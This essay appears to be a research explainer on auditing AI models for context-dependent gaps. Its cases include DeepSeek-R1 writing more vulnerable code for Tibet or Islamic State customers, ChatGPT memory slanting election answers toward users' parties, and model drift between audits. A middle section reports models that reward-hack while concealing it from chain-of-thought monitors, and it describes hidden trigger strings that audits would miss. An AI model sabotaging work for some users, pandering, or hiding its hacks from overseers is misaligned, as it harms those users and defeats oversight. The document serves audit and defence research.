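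Courts meet the same problem when someone exposed to a toxic chemical falls ill. Some American courts have asked whether the exposure at least doubled the risk, because a smaller increase would not make the exposure the more likely cause of a given illness. By that standard, the rate of vulnerable code would have to reach 38 percent. It was 42.1 percent for a control system run by the Islamic State and 27.2 percent for Tibet.

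A customer of an AI model can repeat the event, which a sick worker can't. Suppose the institution runs its original request 100 times with the phrase and 100 times without it. If the flaw appears in 60 programs with the phrase and 2 without, the phrase probably caused it in at least 58 of the 60. If it appears in 30 and 28, there is little reason to think the phrase caused it. These runs use the customer's own task, so they are much more informative about the flawed program than an average over 50 other tasks. But they require the same model with the same settings, which the customer may no longer be able to get.

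### From a gap to its cause

CrowdStrike says that it lacks the information to determine why DeepSeek-R1's code varied. At least four explanations would fit a real gap.

DeepSeek might have deliberately trained the model to write worse code for groups that the Chinese government dislikes. CrowdStrike considers this unlikely.

The gap might be a side effect of other training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained the model to refuse certain subjects or give approved answers about them. CrowdStrike suggests this could have led to "emergent misalignment", in which narrow training causes bad behaviour elsewhere. In the experiments that introduced the term, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Those experiments make CrowdStrike's explanation more plausible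 but don't test it, because CrowdStrike proposes the reverse, that political training led to insecure code.

A third possibility is that the model learned an association from ordinary text, without anyone deliberately training it on politics. If most of the code in its training data for small activist groups came from amateur websites, it might produce code of similar quality for a similar customer.

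Or the phrase may distract the model. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning sometimes digressed into whether helping Falun Gong might be against policy. A model that uses part of its reasoning this way might check its code less carefully.

These explanations predict different results in further tests:

| Possible cause | Comparisons that would support it | Evidence from training or from inside the model |
|---|---|---|
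| Deliberate training | No gap before the later stages of training | Examples or scoring rules that reward worse code for certain customers |
| Side effect of political training | No gap before the political training, and a gap after it | The gap disappears when the developer repeats the training without the political examples |
| Learned association | A gap already present in the base model, and perhaps in other developers' models | Internal patterns linked to amateur code become stronger when the phrase appears |
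| Distraction | Similar gaps for phrases that are equally odd but harmless | The gap closes when something brings the model's attention back to security |

A base model has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. DeepSeek has published the one from which it made R1, so outsiders could test it. A base model continues text instead of obeying requests, so the researcher would give it the beginning of a program, with a comment at the top naming the customer. If the base model already writes worse code for Tibet, the later training can't be the original source of the gap. If it doesn't, the later training is the likely source, but the comparison can't show whether DeepSeek intended the effect.

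CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, which DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and found that this model's biases were often more extreme than R1's. The smaller model may therefore have acquired the tendency from those answers, but Llama might already have had it. To rule that out, CrowdStrike would need to publish results for the original Llama with the same phrases.

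Internal measurements can test a cause more directly. A model represents text as long lists of numbers. Researchers can look for patterns in them that correspond to a concept, then suppress a pattern and see whether the output changes. When Karvonen and Marks suppressed the patterns for race and gender in their hiring study, most of the gaps disappeared. That is good evidence that those patterns contributed to the decisions, but it doesn't show how the model acquired them. The same limit applies to Hirundo's alteration of Qwen3-Coder. It closed the gaps, but a change that closes a gap doesn't necessarily reverse whatever caused it.

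A customer with an insecure program is equally exposed whether or not the developer planned the flaw, and can reasonably switch to another model because of the gap alone. But the right remedy depends on what caused the gap. If the model performs worse because the customer's name is an irrelevant detail in the prompt, removing the name may be enough. If the model learned an association from text that every developer uses, switching to a competitor may not help. A critic would need evidence about DeepSeek's training to accuse it of sabotage.

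### Why reasoning text is incomplete evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may suggest the cause of some outcomes but not others. DeepSeek-R1, for example, called Falun Gong "a sensitive group" before refusing to write code for it. The remark makes politics a likely reason for the refusal, but it doesn't explain flaws in the programs that the model did deliver.

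A model's reasoning text can also leave out what influenced its answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which training put pressure on the model's reasoning text as well as its answers. The run was not part of any released model. Google looked for reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to get a high training score instead of doing the task. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common during the run, while words about hacking became 61 percent less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

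Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning text, the model kept talking about hacking roughly as much, which suggests that the pressure caused the silence.

A developer may produce the same effect without training on the reasoning. In small artificial tasks, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising a model for mentioning something in its answer also removed it from the reasoning, even when it was relevant to the task. (CoT is short for "chain of thought", another name for reasoning text.) If DeepSeek penalised political remarks in R1's answers, R1 may have learned to leave them out of its reasoning too. The absence of such remarks would then be weak evidence that politics did not affect its answers.

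The problem affects more than one company. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8 percent of Claude Mythos's reasoning texts to the system that scored the model in training. The error also affected two earlier Claude models. An outside auditor usually cannot tell whether something similar happened to the model under test.

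A remark about the cue doesn't prove that the cue influenced the output either. A model may mention a detail, such as the developer's background in Gupta and colleagues' coding study, without being influenced by it. With an open model like R1, a researcher can test this by deleting the remark from the reasoning and letting the model continue. If the code then becomes safer, the remark was probably part of the cause. If nothing changes, the cue may still affect the code in a way the text doesn't show.

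### From no gap to no problem

Suppose an auditor tests many contexts, such as different customers, and finds no gap in any of them. The model might still do worse work in contexts the auditor didn't try.

If a share q of all contexts is affected, the chance that a randomly drawn context is unaffected is 1 − q. The chance that n random contexts are all unaffected is (1 − q)ⁿ. To get an upper bound with 95 percent confidence, the auditor finds the value of q that makes this chance 5 percent. For small q, the answer is close to:

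q = 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, rounded up. CrowdStrike's test used 121 contexts, and 3/121 is about 2.5 percent. So an auditor who found no gap in 121 random contexts could say with 95 percent confidence that at most about one context in 40 is affected.

This assumes that each test is certain to detect an effect. If the power of each test is only s, the bound becomes 3/(n × s). Here is what that means for 121 contexts, when the effect to be found is a rise in vulnerable code from 19 to 27.2 percent:

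| Programs per context | Threshold for a gap | Power | Largest share of contexts that could be affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Any | 100% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | Corrected for 121 comparisons | 80% | 3.1% |
| 250 | p below 0.05 | 59% | 4.2% |
| 250 | Corrected for 121 comparisons | 9% | 28% |

The last row is the most realistic for a test of CrowdStrike's size. Without a correction, an auditor would very likely get a false alarm in at least one of the 121 contexts. With the correction, the test misses most effects of this size, so even if it found no gap in any context, more than a quarter of them could still be affected. Effects smaller than the minimum detectable effect could be even more widespread.

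The bound also requires that the contexts be chosen at random, but CrowdStrike selected its own. Its 121 versions contain only 32 different phrases, and most combine the same few. If the model reacts to single phrases, a clean result would be closer to passing 32 tests than 121. The bound would then be about 9 percent, even if the contexts had been chosen at random and the audit detected every effect.

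The right population from which to randomly sample contexts isn't obvious. A company could sample its customers' real system prompts, and the bound would then apply to those customers. An outside auditor who makes up a list of customers gets a bound that applies only to that list.

### Cues that nobody thought to test

A random sample can easily miss a rare cue. If only one context in 10,000 is affected, a sample of 121 has about a 1.2 percent chance of including one, and the auditor would need about 30,000 contexts for a 95 percent chance. A cue this rare hardly matters to a typical customer, but the affected customers may be those who most need safe code, such as an exiled opposition group.

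Auditors usually find rare cues by guessing them. CrowdStrike says that the political biases it studied were to some extent "easy to anticipate and thus prove". An auditor who already suspects that mentioning Tibet affects the output may need only a few tests. Nobody would think to test whether a model writes worse code for projects that use an obscure accounting package, although an accident of training could also produce that flaw. Combinations of cues are even harder to find, because a list of 1,000 phrases contains 499,500 pairs, and a model might react to "Tibet" only when the prompt also mentions a control system.

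Because programs are easy to generate, an auditor can do better than guess which cues matter, by screening many cues roughly and then testing the suspicious ones properly. For example, the auditor could take 2,000 phrases from real requests and have the model write 50 programs with each, on a mixture of tasks. At a normal rate of 19 percent, about nine or ten of the 50 would be vulnerable, and the auditor would keep every phrase with at least 15. If the programs are independent, this keeps only about 4 percent of the harmless phrases but more than 90 percent of those that raise the rate to 39 percent. It keeps only about 40 percent of those that raise it to 27.2 percent, so it misses most effects of that more modest size.

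The second round must use new programs, preferably for new tasks. Some of the phrases kept after the first round did badly by chance, so reusing their original results would exaggerate the effect.

An auditor can also use fewer requests by putting several unrelated phrases in one prompt, for instance as a list of past customers in a project file. If the code is as good as usual, the auditor can set all the phrases aside for now. If the code is worse, the auditor splits the list in half and tests each half. The method fails when a phrase loses its effect when listed with others, or when one phrase makes the code better and another makes it worse.

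An outcome-based audit cannot rule out a deliberately hidden cue. A developer who wanted to harm one customer could make the trigger a long, specific string of text that appears only in that customer's files. A search through ordinary phrases would almost certainly miss it. A customer worried about this would learn more from a narrower test, in which they run the model on their own files with the identifying details present, and again with them replaced.

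### From the tested model to next year's model

Employers change slowly, but a company that sells access to a model can replace it overnight. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how this affects an audit. Models read a start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in university and in name, which signalled gender and origin. Facchini ran the test three times, in September 2025, a year later, and five weeks after that, with 248,400 requests in total.

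By the second round, the developers had retired two of the four models used in the first, and the service Facchini had used to reach a third no longer offered it. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name, and Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts as before.

GPT-4.1's pattern of preferences probably changed between 2025 and 2026, though the evidence for any one change is weak. In 2025 it gave founders from elite universities such as Harvard and Oxford 0.47 standard deviations more money than founders from less prestigious ones such as Utah and Sussex. In 2026 the difference was 0.37, and a 0.30 advantage for French names over White American ones had disappeared. A joint test of nine such effects gave a p-value of 0.005, but no single change was significant once Facchini corrected for multiple comparisons and allowed for the small number of names.

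The reason is unknown. OpenAI may have changed how it runs the model or replaced it, and the 2025 records don't name the model that answered. Ordinary variation is also hard to rule out, because Facchini repeated each 2026 test only once. GPT-4.1's results barely changed in the five weeks between the last two rounds, but Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in the same period, though the model's name stayed the same.

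The direction of the main effect was much more stable than its size. Every model in every round favoured elite founders, 16 results out of 16. An old audit may therefore still give a fair idea of what to look for in a newer model. Facchini uses this preference because it is large enough to track, and doesn't claim that it is unfair, since a degree might predict success.

An outcome-based audit may not show which outcome to measure. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its 2026 successor did so 33 points more often. Among founders who received funding, the gap in investment size fell from about €30,000 to about €9,000. An auditor who had decided in 2025 to track only investment size would have reported a large improvement.

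New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and a company can rely on the result for up to a year. Facchini found no developer that promised a year's notice before withdrawing a model. Stated notice periods ranged from none to six months, and OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model despite policies of six months. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash while still accepting the old name. Users could not tell from the answers that the model had changed, and would have learned of it from Google's list of changes.

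Facchini proposes repeating an audit when the model changes instead of on a fixed date, and labeling every response with the model that produced it. Until developers label responses reliably, a company can rerun a fixed set of requests at regular intervals to get warning of a change. Detecting an 8-point change in a gap takes about twice as many programs at each date as detecting an 8-point gap in a single audit, because the comparison includes the uncertainty of both audits.

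Open models avoid the problem because anyone who downloads the files can keep using the same version. CrowdStrike tested a downloaded copy of R1, so another team could test the same files today. But its results don't describe DeepSeek's app, which may add its own filters and instructions.

### From the model to the product people use

Most audits query a model through a programming interface, without the instructions, search tools and records of past conversations that are present when ordinary users talk to a chatbot. The model may also detect the audit. Recruiting real users is one way to avoid both problems.

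*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, did this in the last days before the US midterm elections. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. Each participant installed a browser extension, which sent questions about candidates, government policy, local election news and how to vote through the participant's own account. ChatGPT can adapt its answers using its memory of earlier conversations. The extension asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off.

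Repeating the questions showed how much answers varied by chance, so the researchers could measure how much more an answer with memory differed from one without. Judge models from Anthropic and OpenAI rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side), without information about which answers had used memory.

Answers with memory differed from answers without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other, which is about a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. Answers with memory also shifted 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, Tameez (2026) reports from the same study that answers with memory were 3 percent shorter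 and cited government websites slightly less often.

A test through the programming interface would have missed this effect, because it would have had no memories to switch on. The matched pair is also unusually strong, because the same person asks the same question in both conditions. But a memory contains much more than a party preference, and may include the user's job, town and family. The study therefore shows the effect of turning memory on, but can't show which remembered fact caused the shift.

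The results are preliminary, and two features of the design may have affected them. A personalized answer can mention something about the user, which would let a judge guess that memory was on. Even with memory off, ChatGPT often still has access to a user's name and approximate location, so the comparison leaves out any slant caused by those details.

*AI Pandering* (2026) studied the same question by having a language model play users in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok. The simulated users showed their politics without stating them, and both chatbots adapted their answers. This agrees with the Princeton study, and the two results together are more convincing than either alone. Simulated users give the researcher more control over what information the chatbot has, while the Princeton study shows what happens with memories that real users have built up.

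### When small gaps add up

A tenth of a point on a seven-point scale is too little for most readers to notice. Whether it matters depends partly on how many people get such answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites surveys in which 8 to 40 percent of US adults, or roughly 20 to 110 million people, had used AI for information about elections, depending on the wording of the question.

Multiplying the slant by the number of users doesn't measure the harm, because nobody has measured how much a shift of this size affects votes. The shifts also went in opposite directions, so their effects on an election result might largely cancel out, even though Democrats and Republicans would still get slightly more different accounts of the same events. Researchers would therefore need the net shift to study election results, but the distance between the two groups to study political division.

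An average shift of a tenth of a point can also hide a few large changes. In one example from the study, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked how to vote for the Senate. The answer scored 0 with memory off. With memory on, it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. A slight change in emphasis for everyone is a different problem from an outright recommendation for a few, so an auditor should report how the shifts are distributed.

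Flaws in code are easier to add up, because each additional vulnerable program is a complete failure for whoever runs it. If a phrase in the prompt raises the rate of vulnerable code by 1 percentage point, about 10,000 more programs will be vulnerable for every million that developers generate with that phrase. If the model repeats the same mistake, an attacker who learns to exploit one program may be able to exploit the others.

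Small gaps can also add up for one customer. Suppose a system has 20 separate parts, each with a 5 percent chance of containing a serious flaw. The chance that at least one part is flawed is 64 percent. If the model does slightly worse work for this customer and the chance per part rises to 6 percent, the chance of at least one flawed part rises to 71 percent. An auditor who tested single functions with a margin of 2 points would have called this customer's code equivalent to other customers' code, despite the 7-point gap for the whole system.
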